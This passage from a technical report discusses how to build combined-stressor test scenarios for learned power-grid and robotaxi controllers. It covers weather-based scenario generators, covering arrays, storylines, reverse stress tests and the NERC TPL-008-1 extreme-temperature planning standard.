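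These are good arguments for running single-stressor tests first, but they do not justify treating a pass as evidence about combinations. A suite can add joint tests and keep the benefits of the single ones. PowerZooJax already reports results for ordinary conditions, extra demand and tighter line limits, so a useful comparison needs only one more test, with both stressors together. For the learned controller with penalties, overloads occur in 5.9% of steps under ordinary conditions. Extra demand adds 3.0 percentage points, and tighter limits add 9.7. If the effects simply added up, the joint test would produce overloads in 18.6% of steps. A much higher figure would show that the stressors make each other worse, and the line running at 80% of its limit is a reason to expect that.

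## Generating scenarios that keep stressors linked

A test that combines two stressors needs a severity, a duration and a starting time for each. Experts can choose these by judgement, but they may leave out links between the stressors they don't know about. The alternative is to generate scenarios from weather records or physical models, which already contain many of the links. Most of the work concerns weather, because it is the shared cause of the stressors in so many grid emergencies. The methods differ mainly in how far their scenarios can go beyond past events.

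### Reusing the weather record

The simplest method is to calculate how past weather would affect a present or planned power system. Bloomfield (2025), in *Reasonable worst case stress test scenarios for the UK energy sector*, fed the weather of 1940 to 2022 into models of several power systems. This produced linked series of electricity demand, wind power and solar power for each system, which a tester can search for the periods when other power plants would have to supply the most.

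Nobody can dismiss a replayed week as impossible, because its weather really happened. But the worst week on file is only the worst in 83 years, and a once-in-200-years winter has a 34% chance of appearing in a record of that length. The record also reflects the past climate, and Bloomfield ran projections of the future climate through the same models too.

Block resampling cuts the record into pieces, such as weeks, and joins them in a new order. Each piece keeps together the demand, wind and temperature from the same hours. Two severe weeks from different winters can then follow one another. This tests fuel stocks and repair crews harder than either week alone, although no hour is worse than the worst on record. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) notes that climate scientists have used resampling, with some signal processing, to build 1,000 alternative versions of the observed climate.

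The method can create unrealistic jumps where two blocks join. Temperature may change by 15 degrees everywhere at once at midnight on Sunday, which no real cold front would cause. Longer blocks have fewer joins but also give fewer new combinations. Shuffling demand, wind and temperature separately avoids neither problem and also destroys the links between them.

The tester can also fit a distribution to each stressor and a copula to the way the stressors move together, then draw a set of ranks from the copula and convert each rank back into degrees or megawatts. Some scenarios will exceed the highest observed values if the fitted distributions extend past them. How often the extremes coincide depends on the choice of copula, and the tester can seldom tell from a short record which copula is right.

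Copulas also become hard to use at the scale of a real grid. Temperature, wind and demand at 50 places make 150 variables and 11,175 pairs, and the tester has to estimate the dependence within each pair. A copula fitted to daily values generates each day separately, so the tester needs another model to join the days into a plausible week. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds that such methods do not explicitly represent how far an event extends across a region.

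### Pooling thousands of simulated winters

Weather and climate models can supplement the short record. Forecasting centres routinely rerun their models from past dates to check how accurate their forecasts would have been. They do many runs from each date, with slight differences between them. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the runs soon diverge, and each simulates a winter that could have happened but didn't. The UNSEEN method ("UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles") pools these runs and treats them as one very long record.

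*High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* introduced the method after south-east England had 30% more rain in one January than in any other January for over a century. *Recent European marine heatwaves are unprecedented but not unexpected* built a sample of 2,520 simulated summers from 105 runs for each of 24 years.

Hutchins, Brayshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Unprecedented daily winter extremes for the UK energy sector*, applied UNSEEN to cold weather with little wind, a combination that worries grid operators. They used a Met Office system that starts ten runs every November and continues each for more than ten years, which gave them about a hundred times as many winters as the 66 on record. For every simulated day, they calculated electricity demand from temperature and wind power from wind speed, then subtracted wind power from demand to get demand net of wind,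 the amount all other sources have to supply. The table shows the estimated chance of breaking each record in a given winter.

| Record | In the climate of 2024–25 | In the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Coldest day | 1.3% | About 12% |
| Calmest day | 0.4% | About the same |
| Highest demand net of wind | 1.0% | About ten times as high |

The large sample made the estimates much more precise. From observations alone, the level that demand net of wind reaches once in 20 years could be from 45 to 47.4 gigawatts (GW). The pooled runs narrowed the range to 45.7 to 45.9 GW.

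They also showed that each winter's hardest day nearly always had very little wind, while demand varied widely. Among the most severe fifth of these days, wind power stayed at about 2.5 GW while demand rose from 47 to 51 GW. To make a hard British winter day harder, a tester should therefore start with a calm day and lower the temperature, since there is little wind left to remove.

Running the climate model more times reduces the error due to chance but not any error in the model itself. If the model ends cold spells too early, it does so in all of its thousands of simulated winters, and the narrow range around the estimate does not reflect that error. Hutchins and colleagues also assumed that demand responds to cold as it did in 2017, an assumption that will become less accurate as more homes switch to electric heating. They studied single days, although they note that multi-week cold spells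 matter for gas storage.

### Restarting the weather just before an extreme

Even thousands of simulated winters contain few of the very worst events, and nearly all the computing time goes to ordinary weather. Ensemble boosting instead starts from an extreme event that a climate model has already produced. The researcher goes back to several days before the peak, makes tiny changes to the state of the atmosphere, and reruns the model many times. Some reruns produce milder events than the original, and others produce worse ones.

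*A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) describes such reruns for heatwaves around Paris. For each of three simulated heatwaves, researchers restarted the model on each of the 12 days from 15 to 4 days before the peak. They ran it 100 times from each day, changing the humidity by amounts no larger than a computer's rounding errors. This gave 3,600 heatwaves, each within a 50-day run.

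Boosting also works for simultaneous extremes in different places. In September 2023, a stationary area of high pressure over Europe coincided with heavy rain in some regions and heat in another. *Omega-blocks with spatially compounding extremes over Europe* (2026) used boosting to simulate events very similar to the real one. Runs that started shortly before the peak stayed close to the real event, while those that started earlier varied more and were sometimes more extreme.

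The starting time is therefore the critical choice. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2025) explains that starting late leaves the runs too little time to diverge, while starting early may lose the event. Sudden events such as cloudbursts are especially difficult because they can end before the runs diverge.

Boosting by itself doesn't give probabilities either, as *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024) points out. If 400 of 3,600 reruns break a record, that fraction depends on which heatwaves the researchers chose and when they started the reruns. Finkel and O'Gorman showed that a well-chosen starting time and additional statistics can recover accurate frequencies for very rare extremes, though in a simplified model of storm tracks. A tester who only wants severe and physically plausible weather doesn't need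 the frequencies.

An optimiser can choose the changes to the starting conditions instead of leaving them to chance. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used one to find small changes that would send Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, along a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. This method is close to searching for failures, but it targets bad weather and doesn't involve a controller.

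### Learned models and storms stronger than any in their training data

A generative model learns from examples of weather and produces new ones that resemble them. Liu and colleagues trained one on summer temperatures across the Middle East and North Africa. One neural network produces 30-day sequences of temperature maps, and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. They also gave the second network information about which places tend to have extreme heat together, so that the first would have to reproduce this pattern. They report better results than with an earlier model that lacked this information.

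Such models can make a small record look large. Liu and colleagues had 2,268 training sequences from real weather, but these overlapped heavily because they came from 36 summers, which contain only 108 non-overlapping 30-day periods.

AI weather models, which learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, can also supply scenarios. They run tens of thousands of times faster than physical models. *Huge Ensembles Part II* used one to produce 7,424 parallel versions of the weather of summer 2023, each 15 days long. Barnes (2026), in *Extremes on Rewind*, used a related model to work backwards from a chosen extreme, generating 1,000 different 66-hour histories that lead to it. These histories could help test how a controller prepares for one known disaster, although 66 hours is too short for a slow build-up like the one in Texas.

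For emergencies worse than any on record, speed matters less than whether a learned model can produce events more extreme than its training examples. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* using the model FourCastNet. They trained some copies on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For other copies, they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which took out roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For a third group, they removed the same amount of data at random but left the strong cyclones in.

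All the copies then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. The copies that had trained on strong cyclones did fairly well. Forecasts from the copies that had trained without them barely fell below 980 hPa, and when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Removing data at random did little harm, so the errors came from the missing storms rather than the smaller amount of data.

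Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this, because all three groups forecast global weather and weaker cyclones about equally well. A tester who chose a scenario generator by its average accuracy could therefore pick one that turns every catastrophic storm into a moderate one, and the controller would pass without ever facing a catastrophic storm.

Copies of the model trained without strong cyclones from one ocean, but with those from other oceans, could still forecast some of the missing kind. Learning from other regions may also explain a real forecast. In April 2024 the Dubai area had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, against a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. Two AI models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this was probably because they had learned from similar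 storms elsewhere.

That is encouraging for a grid that has never had a severe freeze but whose neighbours have, though less so for record-breaking events in general. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several AI models with a leading physical one on hundreds of thousands of local records from 2018 and 2020. The AI models made larger errors for record heat, cold and wind, and the further an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. They forecast temperatures that were too high during record cold, so scenarios from such a model would understate heating demand in the weeks when it matters most.

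All these models predict a single outcome, and newer ones that produce a range of outcomes do better in some respects. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one of the newer models, FGN, located cyclones better than the leading physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. The peak winds it predicted were still too weak. Better data may solve this problem, since *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system, trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database, whose intensity forecasts beat those of specialised physical models. However, that paper doesn't repeat the test of withholding the strongest storms.

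On this evidence, learned models are good for producing many variations on extremes in their training data, but it is doubtful that they can reliably produce stronger ones. Sun and colleagues propose using physical models to generate stronger storms, by boosting or similar methods, and adding those storms to the learned models' training data.

### From a weather map to a winter week on the grid

To build a scenario for a grid controller, the tester has to turn weather into demand, wind power, power plant failures and fuel shortages. These stay linked only if the tester derives them all from the same weather.

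For a cold week, for example, the weather model supplies hourly temperature and wind speed at each city, wind farm and power plant. Temperature in the cities gives the demand for electricity, and wind speed at the wind farms gives their output. The next step is to work out which power plants fail.

Mahmud and Dubey (2026), in *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance*, offer a method for gas-fired generators, based on winter records from New York State for 2013 to 2022. They first measure how much cold has built up over the past day:

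C = max(0, −T₀) + Σ λᵏ max(0, −Tₖ), for k = 1 to 24,

where Tₖ is the temperature in °C k hours ago and λ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to older cold. At −10°C, C is 10 in the first freezing hour. If λ were 0.9, it would reach about 93 after a full day at that temperature. A long freeze thus counts for far more than a brief one, as it should when water in pipes takes hours to freeze.

An equation of the same general form as the one for PJM's generators then gives the chance that a new failure begins in that hour, based on C and demand. Two more steps estimate how much capacity the generator loses and for how long. In the worst conditions on record, the hourly chance of a new failure reached 24%, and failed generators kept an average of only 13% of their capacity. The median full outage lasted 12.7 hours.

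The public data do not identify individual plants, so the 24% is the chance that a failure begins somewhere in the state's gas fleet. A tester who mistakenly applied it to each of 80 generators would have about 19 fail in the first hour. Murphy and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it was fitted to individual generators in PJM's territory.

The fourth step is to model fuel supply, since some working generators may have no fuel. This step has to run inside the simulator so that the loop between gas and electricity seen in Texas can develop. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) concludes that better winter protection since 2021 has weakened but not eliminated the link between cold and generator failure in Texas, and that gas suppliers can still cut deliveries when temperatures fall. Failure rates from before 2021 therefore need adjusting, but the fuel step is still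 necessary.

The table describes an invented grid with 80 gas-fired generators of 500 MW each and some wind farms. The reserve is the generation left after meeting demand.

| Day | Temperature | Demand (MW) | Wind power (MW) | Generators broken | Generators without fuel | Reserve (MW) | Reserve if 3 generators are out every day (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5°C | 29,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 0 | 15,000 | 14,500 |
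| Tuesday | 0°C | 31,500 | 4,000 | 4 | 0 | 10,500 | 11,000 |
| Wednesday | −5°C | 34,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 2 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| Thursday | −10°C | 36,500 | 1,000 | 16 | 6 | −6,500 | 3,000 |

The last column shows the result if the tester gets the weather, demand and wind right but uses the winter's average failure rate, 3 generators out of 80, at every temperature. Thursday's shortage of 6,500 MW becomes a surplus of 3,000 MW. Drawing failures at random hardly helps, because Thursday is short of power only if at least ten generators are out, and independent draws at the average rate produce that on about 1 such day in 1,200. When failures are linked to the cold, at least ten generators are out on nearly all such days.

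The standard planning method wrongly treats failures as independent of each other. It also assumes that available capacity is independent of demand, which *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* considers the more fragile assumption on grids with a lot of wind and solar power. Both assumptions are wrong in a deep freeze, because the cold causes many failures at once and also raises demand. *A Framework for Balancing Power Grid Efficiency and Risk* (2024) compared grid plans that did and did not account for the effect of temperature on failures, but its experiment could not capture the full difference.

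If a tester draws failures afresh every hour, outages will tend to be too short, even if the failure rate for each temperature is right. A generator that freezes at 6 a.m. would probably be back by 7, although in about half of cases it should still be out at the evening peak. Mahmud and Dubey avoid this by drawing a duration for each failure. Their durations depend on how much capacity is lost but not on whether the cold continues, so they may be too short for a freeze like the one in 2021, when some plants stayed frozen for days.

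The controller should receive only the readings and forecasts that would have been available at each moment, including their errors and delays. If it receives Thursday's true temperature on Monday, it can prepare in ways that no operator could.

### Blackouts, robotaxis and scenarios written by language models

The same approach suits a robotaxi fleet, with a power-cut map replacing the weather map. The map determines which traffic signals are dark and which mobile phone masts lose power. The signals and traffic determine how often each car asks for help, and the masts affect how long each answer takes. A tester who drew the requests of 800 cars independently, at their everyday rate, would never get the surge that overwhelmed Waymo's helpers in San Francisco.

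Some links between stressors aren't recorded in any data file. For example, Waymo's hotline for fire crews and its remote help service probably shared staff. Facts like this turn up in incident reports and hearings, and a language model can draft scenarios from thousands of pages of such material. Each draft is a story, such as an earthquake that blocks streets, cuts power and brings crowds onto the roads.

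A language model's story can sound convincing and still be impossible. It might have a generator producing more than its capacity or a fire engine crossing the city in a minute. The tester has to translate the story into exact inputs and let a simulator calculate the consequences. How often a language model suggests an event also doesn't show how likely the event is, because the text it was trained on covers famous disasters more than obscure ones. Language models are therefore best used to propose links that the weather-based methods would miss, with severity and timing set by physical models and data.

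### Checking a scenario generator

The most important check is whether the generated scenarios reproduce joint extremes, because matching each stressor's separate record is not enough. The tester sets aside some data before building the scenario generator, then compares how often two stressors both exceed a high threshold at the same time in the generated scenarios and in the held-out data.

Liu and colleagues did this with 1,000 years of simulated climate. They trained their model on 36 of those years, kept 660 others for checking, and repeated the exercise with six different training periods. The long checking period makes it possible to estimate much more precisely how often extremes coincide. Suppose that on the hottest 1% of summer days in one place, a second place is also extremely hot 30% of the time. In 36 summers, the first place has about 33 of these days, and the estimate of the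 30% could easily fall anywhere from 14% to 46%. In 660 summers it has about 607, and the range narrows to between 26% and 34%. The true ranges are wider because hot days come in spells.

Only a climate model can supply 660 years of weather under constant conditions. Passing the check shows that the learned model can recover the climate model's extremes from a short sample, but the climate model might have its own errors. Hutchins and colleagues tested their climate model against real weather by drawing 10,000 samples from it, each as long as the observed record, and checking that the coldest days and the calmest days on record were typical of those in the samples. For cold and calm occurring together, they compared the overall distributions, which is a weaker test of the rarest days.

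When a scenario generator fails a joint check, it helps to know whether the stressors are too weak or wrongly linked. Chalumeau and colleagues separated these errors by replacing each wind speed and pressure with its rank. FGN's cyclones were too weak, but the rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. An error like that is fairly easy to repair by keeping the ranks and correcting the wind speeds. But the correlation covers all the storms together, so wind and pressure could still be wrongly linked in the very strongest ones.

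The check should also catch a scenario generator that produces too many disasters. A generator that exaggerates everything will do well if testers only check whether it can reproduce known extremes. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by also examining the cases in which a forecast exceeded the record, including those in which the actual weather did not.

Testers can check scenarios against physical laws without any historical record. In a cyclone, away from the surface, the pull of low pressure towards the centre should roughly balance the forces on the circling wind. Sun and colleagues found this balance in the weather data but not in FourCastNet's forecasts within about 200 km of the centre. The copies of FourCastNet that forecast strong cyclones well were no more consistent with this balance than those that failed, so a scenario generator needs to pass checks against both the record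 and physical laws. For a power grid, a tester can check that power plants never burn more gas than the pipelines deliver, that wind farms produce nothing in still air, and that no pipe freezes at 10°C.

Testers can also copy the design of the cyclone experiment. For Texas, they could remove February 2021 from the data, rebuild the scenario generator and check whether it ever produces a week as bad. If it never does in thousands of simulated winters, it would probably miss the next unprecedented freeze too.

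## Choosing which combinations to test

Many stressors have no long records or physical models from which to generate scenarios, so testers have to choose the combinations themselves. For example, nobody has 40 years of data on how often a data link fails during a faulty software update. Testers can cover the possible combinations systematically, write out one coherent worst case, work backwards from a failure, or follow a regulator's list. None of these methods requires knowing how likely any combination is.

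### Every pair in eight tests

Suppose a tester lists 20 stressors, each on or off in a given run. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 120 years to test at an hour per run. But eight runs are enough to include every pair of stressors in all four states (both on, both off, and each on without the other).

A set of runs with this property is a covering array. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, define it as a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. In a t-way covering array, every possible combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one row. With three on/off stressors, four of the eight possible tests cover every pair:

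| Test | Line fails | Demand surges | Data link slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The four tests leave out the case in which all three happen together, which a 3-way array would include.

For k on/off factors, the smallest number of tests that covers every pair is the smallest N for which

(N − 1)! / (h! (N − 1 − h)!) ≥ k,

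where h is N/2, rounded up. With N = 7 the left side is 15, too few for 20 stressors. With N = 8 it is 35, so eight tests are enough.

The first of the eight runs has no stressors. The tester switches on each stressor in four of the other seven runs, choosing a different set of four for each. Any two sets of four out of seven share at least one run, so every pair of stressors is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each stressor is also on in some run without the other. There are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven, so eight runs are enough for up to 35 stressors.

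Covering every triple of 20 stressors takes 18 tests. Researchers have known how to build such a set of tests for decades. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) proved that no smaller set exists, with the help of a computer search that ran for almost 512 days.

Adding levels of severity increases the number of tests much more than adding stressors does. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of factors in each combination to be covered. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a factory system with 20 controls that have ten settings each. Covering every pair of settings takes just under 200 tests, compared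 with eight if the 20 controls were on/off switches.

### Too many stressors at once

The eight-test array activates too many stressors at once for testing emergencies. Each stressor is on in four of the seven runs, so the seven runs average more than 11 active stressors each. Software can often process 11 unusual inputs at once, but a power grid with 11 simultaneous emergencies would probably black out under any controller. Some combinations, such as extreme heat with frozen pipes, would also be impossible.

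Testers can exclude impossible pairs and limit how many stressors are active at once. A run with four active stressors covers six pairs, so covering all 190 pairs takes at least 32 runs, compared with 190 runs if each pair is tested by itself. Both numbers are manageable, and engineers can find the cause of a failure more easily when only two or four stressors are active.

Testers can also use variable-strength arrays to cover some groups of factors more thoroughly than others. This works well for stressors that share a cause. A tester might cover every triple among the stressors that a cold front can produce, and only pairs among the rest. Testing only pairs could have missed the three-stressor scenario that ERCOT left out in 2020.

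### How many factors does a failure need?

Testing every pair or triple of factors is most useful if few failures require more than two or three factors to coincide. In 1999, NIST began to study this using 15 years of medical device recalls. One recall concerned a ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Neither setting caused the fault by itself, so testing every pair would have found it if the tester had included suitable values.

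Later studies looked at other kinds of software. The table shows the share of failures that testers could have triggered with a given number of factors. The NASA figures come from Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), and the web server figures come from their other 2010 paper.

| Factors needed | NASA database | Web server |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | About 40% |
| Two or fewer | 93% | About 70% |
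| Three or fewer | 98% | Almost 90% |

In all the programs studied, combinations of four to six factors were enough to trigger every known failure. An early summary, Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the evidence for this "certainly not conclusive". It covered six studies, one of which used errors that researchers had planted. The four-to-six-factor rule is still standard in the field, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) repeats it, citing earlier studies. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, which is too many for critical software.

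### Does the rule hold for controllers?

Software failures need few factors, perhaps because programmers seldom write code that depends on ten conditions at once. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, the faulty code runs only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300.

Physical systems can fail differently from software, because small losses add up. Suppose each of 20 stressors uses 1.5 units of a grid's 10 units of reserve. The grid survives any six together, which use 9 units, but fails under any seven, which use 10.5. A tester who never combined more than six stressors, because no known software failure needed more, would miss every failure of this grid.

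Choosing how severe to make each stressor is also difficult. A covering array needs a short list of values for each factor, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes, but temperature and demand vary continuously. The power line in the earlier example normally runs at 80% of its limit. If demand rises 15% and the limit falls to 85% of its normal value, the line is overloaded. If demand rises 10% and the limit falls to 90%, the line runs at 98% of the reduced limit and passes. Both tests cover the pair "high demand, reduced limit", but only the first reveals the overload. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) partly addresses this by combining 2-way or 3-way arrays with extra tests at the edges of each safety-relevant range.

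An ordinary covering array also does not account for the order of events. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* has a chapter on sequence-covering arrays, which include every order of any t events. Two runs cover both orders of every pair if the second reverses the first. Three events have six possible orders, so covering triples takes at least six runs. The tester still has to choose the gaps between events, because a second line failure five minutes after the first is a different problem from one five hours later. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly treats combinatorial testing as a way to cover fixed features such as road layouts, but says traffic can develop in too many ways to test them all.

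Recent research on learned systems gives only indirect support for the rule. *WM-Cov* (2026), which measures how thoroughly simulated driving tests cover different situations, counts pairs of features because driving failures often come from the interaction of context and behaviour. This supports testing pairs but doesn't show that pairs are enough. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that deep-learning researchers have so far used combinatorial methods to produce varied tests, rather than to predict how disturbances interact. No one seems to have counted the failures of learned grid controllers by number of stressors, as NIST did for software.

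Such a count would be feasible. Pan and colleagues measured their simulator's speed at about 1,100 day-long runs a second. At that rate, running all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 on/off stressors would take about 16 minutes. Researchers could then record the smallest set of stressors that caused each failure. If nearly all failures needed three or fewer stressors, testers could use 3-way arrays with more confidence in slower, more realistic simulators. The result would apply only to that controller and those severities, so researchers would have to repeat the count after retraining the controller.

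### Storylines

A storyline is a physically coherent account of how one emergency could unfold, with no probability attached. Climate scientists use storylines to study severe events whose frequency they can't estimate well. For a controller test, a storyline supplies what a covering array lacks: a reason for each stressor, and therefore a realistic time and order. Here is an invented one for a grid with a lot of solar power:

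- Monday: A heatwave begins. Air conditioning raises demand, and power lines can carry less in the hot air.
- Wednesday, noon: A wildfire starts in the dry vegetation under two power lines, and operators disconnect both so that firefighters can work safely.
- Wednesday afternoon: Smoke dims the solar farms, so the batteries charge to only half their capacity.
- Wednesday evening: The sun sets, but buildings are still hot and demand stays high. The batteries run out at 9 p.m. instead of midnight.

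A covering array might combine "two lines out" with "low solar output" in the same run, but it would include half-charged batteries only if the tester had thought to list battery charge as a factor. In a storyline, the batteries are half charged because smoke has reduced solar output, and a good simulator would calculate their charge without the tester specifying it.

Detailed storylines can mislead because people tend to find them more believable than vague ones, even though every added detail makes a storyline less probable. If a controller fails the wildfire test, engineers have found a real weakness but don't know how urgent it is. A pass is weak evidence too, since the controller may have succeeded only because the fire started at noon. Engineers could check this by running the same storyline with the fire starting at 10 a.m., 2 p.m. and 6 p.m.

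### Working backwards from a blackout

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and works backward to the conditions that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with severe conditions and checks whether the system fails. Bank supervisors adopted the idea after the 2008 financial crisis because many banks' own stress tests had been too mild. They had banks assume that their business had collapsed and work out what could have led to it.

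For a grid, the tester can start with a blackout and look for the mildest combination of stressors that causes it. Take an invented grid with 2,500 MW in reserve and two stressors, extra demand and generator outages. To compare them, the tester measures each in steps, where one step is a typical departure from the winter average. A step of demand uses 300 MW of reserve, and a step of outages uses 400 MW. If the effects add, the grid runs out of reserve when

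300a + 400b = 2,500,

where a is the number of steps of demand and b the number of steps of outages. This line is the failure boundary: any combination beyond it causes a blackout. One way to measure how severe a combination is overall is its straight-line distance from an average day, √(a² + b²).

| Steps of demand | Steps of outages at the boundary | Distance from an average day |
|---|---|---|
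| 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The mildest combination that causes a blackout is three steps of demand plus four steps of outages. The controller would pass both tests if each stressor were raised alone to five steps, because five steps of demand use only 1,500 MW and five steps of outages use only 2,000 MW.

The answer depends on how the tester measures mildness. If the tester added up the steps instead, outages alone would be the mildest cause, at 6.25 steps compared with seven for the combination. The straight-line distance suits stressors that vary independently. If a cold front tends to raise both, combinations of the two should count as milder than this distance implies. Testers should therefore state how they measured severity when they report a reverse stress test.

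The same method works for robotaxis. The earlier estimate for San Francisco assumed 70 remote helpers and one minute per request. At that rate, 420 cars asking every six minutes would fully occupy the helpers, as would 210 cars asking every three. If poor connections stretched each request to 90 seconds, 280 cars asking every six minutes would be enough. The company could compare these numbers with its fleet in each district before a blackout.

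The boundary between the conditions a learned controller survives and those it fails may be irregular. Harsher conditions normally make the physical problem harder, but the controller might fail at four steps of outages and survive five because it chooses a different action. A tester who sees it survive five and assumes it can handle anything milder could miss the failure at four. Plotting the whole boundary also becomes impractical with dozens of stressors, so testers then need an automated search.

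### What American grid planners must test

Grid planners in the United States will soon be legally required to study some combinations. In June 2023, FERC Order 896 directed NERC to write a standard for planning transmission networks for extreme heat and cold. According to NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024), the order required planners to study generator and transmission outages that happen together because of the weather. The resulting standard is TPL-008-1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*.

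The standard divides North America into zones with similar weather. Planners in each zone must agree on one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event, using at least 40 years of temperature data. Each event must be among the 20 most extreme by average temperature over three days. If the 20 were spread evenly over 40 years, the mildest permitted event would be one that occurs about every two years, though planners can choose a much worse one.

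They then build a model of the grid during each event, adjusting demand, generation and power lines for the temperature. This is where the linked outages belong. NERC expects generators and lines that the weather has disabled to be out of service already when the test starts, but the standard sets no minimum number. On top of these conditions, planners test further losses:

| Further loss | If the grid fails during the chosen heat or cold event |
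|---|---|
| None | Planners must write a plan to correct the problem |
| One generator, line, transformer or similar component | Planners must write a plan, which may include load shedding if they document the alternatives |
| Two neighbouring lines on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Planners must consider possible remedies if the failure could spread widely |

The test is therefore mostly the N-1 criterion applied to a very hot or very cold day. This improves on applying it to an ordinary day, but its value depends on how realistically planners set the starting conditions. If they assume too few frozen generators, simulating further losses will hardly make up for the error.

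Planners must also run a second version of each case that changes assumptions about generation, demand or transfers between areas, but one change is enough to comply. The studies consist of a snapshot of the grid and simulations of single disturbances. Neither would show a gas shortage worsening over three days, as one did in Texas.

FERC asked NERC to consider including probabilities. NERC decided against it for now, because the outages in past events differed too much and the data were too limited. That is reasonable for a standard covering a whole continent, although Murphy and colleagues' work on PJM suggests that some regions already have enough data on generators. FERC wanted a fixed list of losses so that neighbouring regions would run similar studies, and it thought a common framework would help auditors.

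FERC (2025) approved the standard on 20 February 2025. It applies to 62 planning coordinators and 204 transmission planners in the United States. The duties begin in stages, which NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) sets out and Kang (2025), in *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, a presentation by an ERCOT engineer, translates into dates:

- From 1 April 2026, planners must have agreed who is responsible for what.
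- From 1 April 2028, they must choose the events and build the models.
- By 1 April 2030, they must have finished the first assessment, and after that they must repeat it at least every five years.

In late 2026, the only part in force is the one that divides the work. ERCOT plans to finish its first study by December 2029, almost nine years after the Texas outage. FERC has strongly encouraged planners to comply early.

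### No matching duty for AI controllers

No rule in force in late 2026 seems to require an AI controller to pass tests against a comparable set of combined stressors. TPL-008-1 concerns the network and its equipment. Planners may assume that operators will switch lines or shift generation after a failure if there is enough time. If a learned controller took over that job, a planner could comply with the standard by assuming that the controller would choose the right actions, without testing it.

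California's new safety-case rule for driverless cars comes closer, but it leaves the choice of combinations to the company unless the regulator specifies some.

TPL-008-1 could still be useful for testing controllers. By 2028, planners in every zone should have detailed models of their grid in extreme heat and cold. A company that wanted to sell a learned controller could run it from those starting conditions, apply the same further losses, and see what it did. Regulators could build on these models, but they would need to add the sequence of events over several days.

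### Testing only what designers can imagine

The main objection to all these methods is that designers include only the stressors and connections they can imagine. A covering array combines only the stressors on its list. In San Francisco, a list limited to dark signals, traffic and slow data links would have missed that the cars and the fire crews' hotline probably depended on the same staff. In Texas, testers could have combined demand, outages and wind in every way without learning that load shedding would cut off power to gas facilities.

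Reverse stress tests reduce the problem a little, because asking "What could keep every helper busy?" can turn up answers that nobody had put on a list. Someone still has to come up with those answers, and the simulator has to include the relevant link.

The usual argument for designed tests is that they are transparent and repeatable. Anyone can read the list and object to what is missing. Engineers can also run the same tests after every software update and see what has changed, which is harder with random scenarios. But publishing a list doesn't ensure that anyone will act on its gaps. ERCOT's assessment was public, and readers could have found the missing combination with a single subtraction.

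Developers can also train their controllers on a public list. A controller trained on the exact 190 pairs in a suite may pass them all but fail when the second stressor arrives ten minutes later than it did in training. Regulators could publish the stressors and the rules for combining them but keep the exact severities and times secret until the test. That would make the results slightly harder for outsiders to check, though regulators could release the details afterwards and draw new ones for the next round.

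The objection is a good reason to use other methods alongside designed tests, but it doesn't justify skipping them. Many dangerous combinations take no imagination to find, because each stressor is already on somebody's list. Testing these takes only a few dozen extra runs. To find stressors missing from the lists, designers can ask people who see the system from outside, such as fire dispatchers and gas suppliers, before the tests begin.

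## Searching for failures with an adversary

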